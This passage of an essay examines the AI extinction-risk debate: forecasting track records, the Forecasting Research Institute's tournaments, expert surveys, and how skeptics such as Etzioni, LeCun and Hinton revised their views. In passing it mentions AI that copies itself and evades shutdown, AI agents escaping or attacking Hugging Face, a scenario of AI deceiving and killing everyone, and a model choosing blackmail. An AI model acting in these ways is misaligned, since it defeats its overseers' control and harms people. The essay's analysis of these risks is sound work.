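Garfinkel acknowledged that the examples in his essay were cherry-picked. He wrote that a full survey would give a better impression of Yudkowsky's record, and put the chance that he would need to correct something at about 50%. It also isn't clear that Yudkowsky's opponents had a better record. In the same 2008 debate, Hanson praised Cyc, a project to type common sense into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

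After a long argument in the comments, Garfinkel posted reflections conceding that he hadn't supported the essay's main thesis, because he never weighed Yudkowsky's unusual experience against his mistakes. He thought he might drop one example. But he still thought people should discuss the records of influential thinkers openly, and he still saw a bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions.

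The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected strongly. He argued that forecasting in a new field is very different from forecasting the weather, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". In his view, people with clean records often have them because they never made a large claim. He accepted that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, but thought readers should correct for that, for example by treating his 90% confidence as 45%, and then take the corrected view seriously.

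Garfinkel answered that having an idea early and judging its probability well are different skills. The first person to take the laboratory-leak theory of COVID-19 seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Ngo thought that for most decisions the exact probability matters less than knowing which considerations to take seriously. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, work to prevent extinction by pandemic matters in only 1 world in 10,000, but if the figure is below 50%, that work keeps more than half its value.

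Garfinkel seems right about probabilities and Ngo about ideas, and both points apply equally to the skeptics. LeCun is a pioneer too, and his record is a reason to take his ideas about world models seriously, however his forecast about the table turned out. But it isn't much of a reason to accept "near zero" as a probability.

### AI 2027 grades itself

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is easier to judge because it made forecasts that could be checked. Early in 2026, two of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, compared its account of 2025 with what had happened. They found that progress on the measures they could quantify had run at very roughly 65% of the forecast pace, though most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

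At that pace, an event that the scenario placed 30 months after publication would arrive after about 46 months, in early 2029 instead of October 2027. Pinker can fairly say that the authors predicted too fast a pace, but a 16-month delay is a poor reason to think that the event won't happen. Nearly all of what the authors graded concerned capabilities and the AI industry, so the grading didn't test the second half of the story, in which the AI deceives everyone and kills them.

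The forecasters also chose the measures and graded their own work, which is a weakness, but anyone can repeat the exercise because the forecasts are public. A complete assessment would also include Kokotajlo's earlier record. In 2021 he published a forecast of the years to 2026 that anticipated the craze for chatbots more than a year before ChatGPT.

Other critics question motives rather than forecasting records, saying that AI companies talk about extinction to excite investors or to win rules that shut out competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in technology. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. This is a good answer to the charge of insincerity, but it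 doesn't show that the warnings are accurate, since a person can be sincerely mistaken for years. The survey is more useful to readers who have to rely on others' judgement, because 1,580 people are harder to cherry-pick than one, but it doesn't show whether such experts are good at forecasting.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped found, compared the risk judgements of domain experts with those of superforecasters, a term from Tetlock's research for people with unusually accurate forecasting records. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 participants from the two groups answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster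 gave 0.38%.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both groups underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
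| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The typical superforecaster had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035, and the typical expert in 2030.

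How much this should raise our trust in the experts depends on how independent the four results are. If we trust two forecasters equally at first, and one gave 8.6% to something that happened while the other gave 2.3%, the odds that the first has the better picture become 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7 to 1. If the results were independent, we could multiply the ratios for all four rows and get about 65 to 1, which would be very strong evidence. But they all reflect one fact, that language models were improving faster than nearly anyone expected. If the results were perfectly correlated, the whole table would be worth about as much as a single row, somewhere between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

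Those odds also cover only AI progress. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured from the air by 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. So the difference between the groups wasn't simply that the superforecasters were pessimistic about technology or that the experts were better informed.

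The institute then checked whether people who had made more accurate short-run forecasts gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is the most direct evidence available on whether a forecasting record should change our trust in a risk estimate, and it favors caution about doing so. However, its accuracy scores combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. A fair test would use only similar subjects, but there are too few related AI results for that. The best and worst groups of participants also differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, so random noise could hide a real connection between accuracy and risk estimates.

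Most individual participants, expert or not, also failed to beat two simple rules, one that nothing will change and one that the current trend will continue. Part of the reason is that many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Extending a trend doesn't help with forecasting extinction, which has no past trend to extend.

### Eleven against eleven

If skeptics were calm mainly because they expected AI to stall, people who agreed about the arrival of powerful AI should roughly agree about the danger. The institute ran a second study in April and May 2023 that bears on this. The study, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and other specialists. For eight weeks the two groups read, wrote forecasts,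 argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Neither group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 changed much. The skeptics' went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Of the six people in the concerned group who lowered their estimates, three credited the reaction of governments and the public to GPT-4, which had just appeared, so they had become less worried even as AI became more capable.

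The study defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than most of this debate, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a world in which machines permanently controlled billions of people wouldn't count. The narrow definition explains only a little of the gap between the camps, which also gave very different probabilities, 1% and 32%, that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

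The skeptics and the concerned group gave similar estimates of the chance of powerful AI by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88%. The researchers defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work.

Dividing each camp's risk estimate by its estimated probability of powerful AI gives a rough conditional risk of 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned. If the skeptics had become certain that powerful AI would arrive, their total risk estimate would have risen only from 0.12% to 0.13%. Their low estimate therefore didn't depend on expecting AI progress to stall.

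Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. The participants and organizers suggested about 250. For the best of them, each person gave the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers could then calculate the probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen, because the probabilities of catastrophe with and without the event, weighted by how likely each case is, must average to the person's current estimate.

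The best crux would be likely enough to matter and would change the estimate a lot. Some of the median answers were as follows.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens / if not | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches a milestone in coding | 70% | 0.12% / 0.12% | 65% | 25% / 16% |
| AI solves novel math problems | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 10% | 20% / 24% |
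| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 23% |
| Two disasters from AI, the later one deadlier | 0.25% | 1.3% / 0.10% | 5% | 17% / 23% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't combine exactly.)

The skeptics thought AI more likely to solve new math problems than the concerned group did, and about as likely to reach the coding milestone. They were more doubtful about robotics and about AI that writes better AI. News about coding and mathematics would barely change their estimate of the risk, but a finding that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down would raise it tenfold. They wanted demonstrations of the dangerous behavior itself and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

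Deadly accidents would lower the concerned group's risk estimate, presumably because people would finally react, but they could raise the skeptics' estimate.

If both sides learned the answer to the question about self-copying AI, one of the best cruxes, the gap between a typical pair of opponents would be expected to narrow from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. The rest of the disagreement would remain after 2030.

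### The part that depends on timing

The 90% and 88% figures don't settle the matter, because the camps disagreed about how long powerful AI would take to far surpass humans in everything. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the skeptics gave 2450.

The camps' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life very bad for people. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the skeptics spread theirs over the centuries. If the skeptics had spread their 30% evenly, only about 2.3% would fall before 2100.

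So the skeptics' lack of concern did depend partly on time, as Ng's joke about Mars did. If AI made in twenty years the progress they expected to take four centuries, some of that 30% would presumably fall within this century, and an estimate of 0.12% would be hard to defend. Their answers about single events don't show this, because the researchers never asked how the estimate would change if several surprises happened together. Several have happened together since 2023, so someone should ask the same 11 people that question.

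The results also may not carry over to LeCun or Kaplan, because few of the skeptics in this study would count as dismissing AI risk. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The study has other limitations. It had only 22 participants, whom the researchers picked because they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the concerned participants. Participants gave their forecasts on most of the cruxes after about ten minutes' thought. The researchers doubt that they found the best questions.

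### Two clusters in a survey of experts

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a larger group, more of whom build AI. Field emailed 1,090 people who had worked or published in machine learning, and 111 responded, two-thirds of them academics. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5.

The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to agree that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

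In the four-step chain, the clusters divide over the goal claim and the control claim. The statement closest to the stall claim is that existing methods can produce AI better at research than the best human scientists. It isn't among the five statements with the strongest correlations, though safety researchers agreed with it more than others did. Of all respondents, 27% agreed with it, while 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least half of the sample must therefore have thought concern was warranted without agreeing that existing methods can produce such AI, so doubting LLMs is a separate opinion from dismissing the risk.

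But 42 percent also agreed that such AI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and Field found that this answer was closely correlated with the others.

Field also found that many experts didn't know the arguments about AI risk. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Among people who knew scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) well, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. He suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

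Some people may doubt AI risk because they don't know the arguments for it, but the causation could run the other way, since people who worry about a danger tend to read about it. The link was also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. When Field had people read a short text about AI, such as an excerpt from Russell, their opinions shifted only slightly, and he couldn't show that the texts had caused the shift. The skeptics in the institute's study read much more and could summarize the other side's case well, but their median estimate of the risk rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

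About one person in ten replied to Field's survey, and people with strong feelings about AI risk may have been more likely to reply. Only 87 of the 111 respondents reached the last third of the questions. The survey included very few safety researchers, and most of them had come through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work. All nine of their average ratings are whole numbers divided by seven, which suggests that every comparison between safety researchers and everyone else relies on just seven safety researchers.

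## What skeptics changed their minds about

Surveys of expert opinion can't show how experts would react to a surprise. AI progress has surprised several well-known skeptics in public, and some have explained how it affected their view of the risk. Their explanations help show which belief had kept each of them from worrying.

The table compares earlier and later statements. A person counts as having changed their mind about risk only if they came to think that extinction or a permanent loss of control was much more or much less likely. A new worry about deepfakes or jobs doesn't count.

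| Person | Capabilities | Existential risk | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 2015: human-level AI no sooner than 2070. 2023: AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | 2015: doubted that people could control it, but thought it remote. Since 2024: 10% to 20% | Both |
| Bengio | 2016: AI systems are primitive. 2023: human-level AI might be a few years away | 2016: fears misplaced. 2023: extinction should be a global priority | Both |
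| Hofstadter | 2022: GPT-3 is clueless. 2023: AI may soon leave people far behind | 2023: feared that AI would eclipse humanity | Both |
| Chollet | 2024: general AI in about ten years. 2025: about five | 2017: no intelligence explosion. Later statements agree | Capabilities |
| Pinker | 2023: doubted exponential improvement. 2026: admitted he had underestimated LLMs | 2018 and 2026: no reason to expect a takeover | Capabilities |
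| Etzioni | 2020: decades from the abilities of a five-year-old. 2023: surprised by general tools | 2014 to 2023: overblown. 2026: wants regulation, worries more about human stupidity | Capabilities |
| Marcus | 2022: deep learning may be near a wall. 2026: superintelligence eventually, but not soon | 2023 and 2026: extinction unlikely, other harms serious | Neither |
| LeCun | 2022 and 2026: LLMs won't reach human level | 2023 and 2026: takeover overblown | Neither |
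| Ng | Expected progress throughout | 2015: like overpopulation on Mars. 2023: couldn't see how AI would cause extinction | Neither, on these statements |
| Brooks | 2018: expected a successor to deep learning. 2024: said LLMs were it | 2014: no malevolent AI for centuries | Neither, on these statements |
| Mitchell | 2019 and 2023: machines lack human understanding | 2019 and 2023: not an existential threat | Neither, on these statements |

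Nobody in the table changed their mind only about risk, though Marcus comes closest. When he signed the letter calling for a pause in March 2023, many readers assumed he now agreed with Musk about superintelligence. He replied in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that his beliefs hadn't changed. He still didn't think LLMs led to superintelligence, and he was worried about companies deploying mediocre, unreliable AI everywhere.

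By September 2026 Marcus was also worried about the power of the leading AI companies. He argues that a decade of warnings about extinction has mainly made them richer, because investors put in billions more after each warning, and that the resulting concentration of power is dangerous in itself. The effect of the warnings is hard to separate from that of the products, which would have attracted investors anyway.

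### Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter

Hinton announced his change of mind on 1 May 2023, when he left Google so that he could speak freely. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 or more years away, but no longer thought so. Within days he estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

His reason came from comparing computers with brains. For most of his career he had assumed that neural networks would improve as researchers made them more like the brain. By early 2023 he suspected that they already learned better than the brain does. By his estimate the largest LLMs had about a trillion connections, against roughly 100 trillion in a human brain, yet they had learned far more facts than any one person. Thousands of identical copies of a digital network can also each train on different data and then combine the changes to their connections,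 so that every copy gains what the others learned. People have to explain things to each other, which is much slower.

But Hinton was never relaxed about what would happen once such machines existed. In 2015 he told *The New Yorker* that he expected no human-level AI before 2070, and also that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. The exception he mentioned was a baby controlling its mother. He used the same example at a conference in Las Vegas ten years later, when he suggested that developers give AI something like maternal instincts. His view of control hardly changed in that decade, but in 2023 he changed his forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. He resembles Ruth, the invented skeptic who always thought the risk would be high if such machines were built. By late 2026 he was warning that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, according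 to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

In 2016, Bengio told *MIT Technology Review* that people who feared dangerous machines didn't realize how primitive the systems were. By the 2019 argument on Facebook, he took the problem of control seriously but was hopeful about it. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, he signed both the letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he said in a TED talk that he did so because AI he had thought decades or even centuries off might be only a few years away.

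He has also said that he knew the arguments about control before 2023 but didn't take them seriously enough, partly because researchers like to believe that their work does good. This bias is a reason to give less weight to the calm of other people who build AI, though pride might also lead researchers to exaggerate how powerful their work is.

Bengio worries most about AI systems that act rather than only answer questions. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that answers questions without having goals of its own. Like LeCun, he thinks a different design would be safer than today's agents, but LeCun's design is built around objectives.

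Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and supervised Mitchell's doctorate, changed his mind most abruptly. In June 2022 he published an article in *The Economist* about nonsense questions he and a colleague had asked GPT-3. When asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had crossed Egypt for the second time, it answered October 2016. A year later he said on a podcast that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought that machines might rival human minds in hundreds of years, if at all. Then programs beat people at chess and Go, learned to translate, and began to hold conversations. He was particularly disturbed that networks with such a simple design could do this, because he had expected thought to need something far more intricate.

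Hofstadter mainly feared that machines would match or surpass human minds, not that they would kill us. Mitchell opens her 2019 book on AI with a 2014 meeting at Google, where he told engineers he was terrified that human creativity would turn out to be easy to mechanize. On a 2023 podcast he imagined machines as far beyond us as we are beyond cockroaches. His reaction is good evidence that LLMs shocked an expert on the mind, but it adds little to the arguments about goals and control. He still wasn't an admirer of LLMs, and a few weeks after the podcast he complained in *The Atlantic* that an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice was nothing like him.

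Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Douglas Hofstadter all became more alarmed when they decided that very capable AI would come sooner than they had expected. But Hinton already doubted that people could control such AI, Bengio already knew the arguments that they might not be able to, and Hofstadter already dreaded machines that could do what he most valued in people. Their changes of mind don't show that a skeptic with different beliefs about control should also have become more alarmed.

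### Chollet's shorter timeline

Chollet's best-known argument about risk is his 2017 essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". In it, he gave several reasons to doubt the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine able to design better machines would set off a runaway series of improvements.

- Intelligence is specialized. A human brain works well in a human body and a human society, and there is no all-purpose version to scale up.
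- Circumstances limit what a mind can achieve. Most people with extraordinary IQs lead fairly ordinary lives.
- Much of human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, so a better brain alone adds little.
- Self-improving systems already exist, and they don't explode. Science uses its discoveries to make better instruments, but although the number of scientists has grown exponentially, Chollet thinks progress has been roughly steady, because each discovery is harder than the last.

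Yudkowsky replied to Chollet's essay within weeks. He argued, among other things, that better brains must matter a great deal, because people and chimpanzees live on the same planet but only people build cities. Chollet could answer that human civilization took thousands of years to accumulate. The harder objection for him is that AI systems can be copied and can run fast, so a company could create something like a new population of scientists within months. That would speed up progress enormously if ideas are the bottleneck, but much less if laboratories and factories are.

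None of these reasons depends on AI stalling, so Chollet could change his timeline without giving them up. In June 2024 he said OpenAI had set back progress toward general intelligence by five to ten years, because it had persuaded other companies to stop publishing and drawn everyone into LLMs. After o3's results on his puzzles, he shortened his estimate of the time left until general intelligence from about ten years to about five. He explained that the new models could adapt to tasks they hadn't seen, which he had long said general intelligence required.

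He still seems to believe the 2017 argument. More recently he wrote on X that raising intelligence is less like making a tower taller than like making a ball rounder, because it approaches a limit. He has also argued that intelligence is a tool for reaching goals, and that a machine would be dangerous only if people gave it goals and autonomy. He made that argument before o3, so we can't use it to judge whether o3 affected his view of risk.

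His essay covers only one route to disaster. If he is right, superintelligence won't appear within a week. But people could still gradually hand companies and governments over to AI at the steady pace he expects, because that doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

### Etzioni's canaries

Etzioni is unusual among the skeptics because he said in advance what would change his mind. He had been arguing against fears of AI since at least 2014, when he wrote an article that UW CSE, the computer science department where he taught, excerpted in the news item *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He argued then that people confuse intelligence with autonomy, and that expecting AI to do what it wants is like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. He also pointed out that programs couldn't yet pass science tests for fourth-graders. That second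 reason no longer held after 2019, when his own institute's program Aristo scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions of an eighth-grade science exam.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, the governance researcher Allan Dafoe and Russell objected to Etzioni's 2016 poll, pointing out that a danger more than 25 years away is still a danger. In February 2020, Etzioni answered the question "How do you know it's far off?" in the same magazine. He proposed four developments that would serve as early warnings of human-level AI, like the canaries miners used to take underground because the birds collapsed before the gas reached a level that killed people.

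| Canary | What Etzioni wanted to see | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that set their own learning problems | A program that decides what to learn, gathers and labels the data, and uses feedback | Partly. Agents write and run machine learning experiments, but people mostly choose the aims |
| Self-driving cars | Driving at human level | Partly. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, within limited areas |
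| AI doctors | Interviewing patients, consulting colleagues and weighing complications across a wide range of cases | Partly. AI does well in simulated consultations, but doesn't do the whole job |
| Real conversation | A voice assistant that can hold a substantive dialogue on a rich topic | Yes, since ChatGPT in November 2022 |

Etzioni illustrated the last one by telling Amazon's Alexa that his trophy wouldn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asking what to do. Alexa didn't know. "When AI can't understand the meaning of 'it,'" he wrote, it is hard to believe that AI is about to take over the world.

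That October, in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), he said that the canaries "haven't yet fallen". He thought GPT-3 was impressive but didn't understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does. He also said that he would start a serious Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, with the whole SAT, the American college entrance exam, including the essays. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 1410 out of 1600 on the SAT, without the essays.

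By early 2023, one of Oren Etzioni's warning signs had clearly appeared, and a program had passed much of the first stage of his own Turing test. At the end of that year he told GeekWire that the biggest surprise was the arrival of general tools, since AI used to need rebuilding for every new task. He credited the new systems with "somewhat limited but very real intelligence". His view of existential risk did not change. In June 2023 he had told *The New York Times* that "hypothetical" was a polite word for what he thought of such talk.

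That is awkward, because the 2020 article did make a commitment. It quoted Ng's remark about Mars and said that Ng was entirely correct until the canaries started dying. It also promised "ample time" after a canary collapsed to design off-switches and agree on red lines that AI must not cross. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a line-by-line reply written while COVID-19 was spreading, called this naive. The critic compared it with refusing to fund disease control until a local epidemic appeared, and thought that off-switches and red lines would be much harder to design than Etzioni supposed. (The critic was no prophet about capabilities, though, and agreed that machines probably wouldn't set their own learning problems within ten years.)

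Etzioni could reply that conversation was a bad canary. People assumed that a machine would need to understand the world to talk well about it, and perhaps LLMs do it another way. That would be a reasonable lesson from a failed test, but it would also mean that "the canaries are still alive" was never much of a reason for calm. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) proposes a way to choose warning signs that depends less on one person's judgment. A group of experts lists milestones and draws a diagram of which ones lead to which others. A milestone that leads to many others is a better warning than one that only looks impressive.

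Etzioni now recommends something close to what he promised in his article to do once one of its warning signs, or "canaries," appeared. In October 2026 he debated the physicist Max Tegmark, who fears an AI takeover. According to Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, they agreed that companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need, but disagreed about whether rogue AI or human error was to blame for the escape of OpenAI's agents. In the excerpt Schlott published in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, Etzioni says he is "terrified" of what democracies do when they regulate out of fear, and that human stupidity worries him more than AI.

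Etzioni stays calm about extinction because of his 2014 argument that intelligence does not bring autonomy. That argument never depended on AI being weak, since a very capable system could still lack autonomy. But its premise is also becoming less secure, because people are deliberately adding autonomy to intelligent systems. Etzioni told GeekWire (2026) that the move from AI that talks to AI that takes action defines the present moment. Even if he was right that one doesn't bring the other, users will often get both.

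Other skeptics have named tests. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* listed checkpoints on the way to extinction by rogue AI that would show when the danger was becoming more pressing. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that they had tried to make predictions that could show whether AI was behaving as they expected. Such tests are more useful if the skeptics who propose them also say what they will conclude if a result goes against them.

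### Tetlock's seven defences

Tetlock collected political forecasts from 284 experts, and in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he described what they said when their forecasts failed. Most kept their theories, and he sorted their explanations into seven defences. The remarks in this table are invented examples from a hypothetical skeptic who forecast that deep learning would stall by 2024.

| Defence | What the skeptic might say |
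|---|---|
| The conditions weren't met | "I was talking about plain LLMs, and these aren't plain LLMs." |
| An outside shock | "Nobody could know that investors would spend so much on chips." |
| Almost right | "Making models bigger did stop working so well, so there nearly was a wall." |
| Only the timing was off | "The wall is still coming." |
| The subject is unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast this technology." |
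| The right mistake | "Too much doubt does less harm than too much hype." |
| Bad luck | "I said 80%, and the other 20% came up." |

Any of these defences can be true. In 1995 Quebec's voters rejected independence by about one percentage point, so a forecaster who had expected Quebec to leave Canada was almost right. Tetlock complained that experts used the defences selectively. They readily said they had almost been right when their forecasts failed, but seldom said they had almost been wrong when their forecasts succeeded.

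He also measured how much experts ought to change their minds. Before the event, he asked them how likely it was if their own view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Suppose an expert is 80% sure that human-level AI is decades away. She thinks a machine able to converse on any subject has a 10% chance of appearing within three years if she is right, and a 60% chance if her rivals are. The chance that she is right and the machine appears is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the chance that her rivals are right and it appears is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If it does appear in that time, her confidence should fall to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.12), or 40%.

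If she falls only to 70%, she has moved a quarter of the distance her own numbers required. Tetlock found that experts who lost such bets tended to move too little, especially those who explained everything with one big idea. Etzioni came close to a bet of this kind with his canaries, but he didn't attach any probabilities, so nobody can calculate how far he should have moved.

### Which unchanged views rely on a defence

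An argument about risk can't be an excuse for a failed forecast if the skeptic made it before the forecast failed. Pinker argued in 2018 that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, before he made the forecasts that Alexander holds against him. He has also admitted his mistake about LLMs without using any of the seven defences. Kaplan has no skepticism about capabilities to defend, since he thinks general intelligence may already be here, but he told Mounk that existential risk from AI is "a made-up risk" that comes mainly from science fiction.

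Marcus defends his record by saying that recent successes vindicate neurosymbolic AI, which implies that his warnings applied to a purer kind of deep learning. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a Pulitzer-level book and making a Nobel-level discovery. Losing would damage his view of capabilities and undermine his reassurance about timing, which is only that machines won't try to take over soon. His doubts about extinction could survive a loss because they rest on how people would fight back.

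LeCun is a mixed case. In an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic* asked him whether LLMs would never reach human intelligence. LeCun replied that "something will get there," but he thought people would no longer be able to call it an LLM by then. He is using the first of Tetlock's defences before his forecast has failed. If any system that succeeds no longer counts as an LLM, no success can show that he was wrong about LLMs.

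One of LeCun's reasons in that interview was already out of date. He said that an LLM spends the same amount of computation on every word, so it can't think longer about a hard question. That is true of a single word, but since 2024 reasoning models had been writing out longer chains of thought for harder questions. He allowed that writing out thoughts works for mathematics and perhaps coding, the subjects where these models then improved most.

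His timeline has changed little. In 2025 he said that the field would need at least five years just to be on a good path to human-level AI, which might arrive within a decade but would probably take longer. Capacity's *Don't listen to CEOs* (2026) reports that he told Axios in May 2026 that researchers had long been too optimistic about such dates. He is calm partly because he expects AI to pass through the level of a rat or a cat before it reaches human level, and that reason depends on his forecast. His trust in guardrails doesn't, but he conceded to Thompson that how to design them is "not a solved problem", which is much of what Byrnes had told him.

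LeCun told Thompson that the biggest danger was a future in which a handful of companies' assistants control everything people read and see. He wanted many open-source assistants for the same reason that countries need a varied press. His fear of concentrated power isn't a retreat from a failed forecast. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from Washington State's public affairs broadcaster, quotes him saying much the same more than a year later. The danger he describes also grows as AI improves, because people will rely more on better assistants.

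Brooks's grading of his forecast about the "next big thing" looks like a case of "almost right", since something big did arrive, but it was more deep learning. His 2014 dismissal of the risk depended on a forecast that malevolent AI was a few hundred years away. Progress since then should have made him less sure of that forecast.

Ng did not make a failed prediction that AI progress would stall. In 2023 he publicly asked people to explain how AI could cause extinction, and discussed it with Hinton. Later that year he wrote in his newsletter that he had given GPT-4 a pretend function for starting a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that people cause them. GPT-4 wouldn't use the function, however he phrased the request. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks an AI would take such an order literally. But he tested a chatbot trained to be harmless, in a short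 exchange, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days on a goal nobody would have thought dangerous, so the experiment can't show how Ng would judge those agents.

Mitchell's 2019 argument also doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. In a *New York Times* article, she responded to Russell's fear that a superintelligent machine might wreck the planet while solving a problem we gave it. She thought it incoherent to imagine a machine that surpassed us in general intelligence but lacked the common sense to see what we meant. Her argument is close to Pinker's point about simple requests and has the same weakness, because a machine might understand what we meant and not care. Both the article and her 2023 debate came before companies were selling agents that work alone for hours, so they don't show what she would say about a model that can explain why blackmail is wrong and then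 chooses it.
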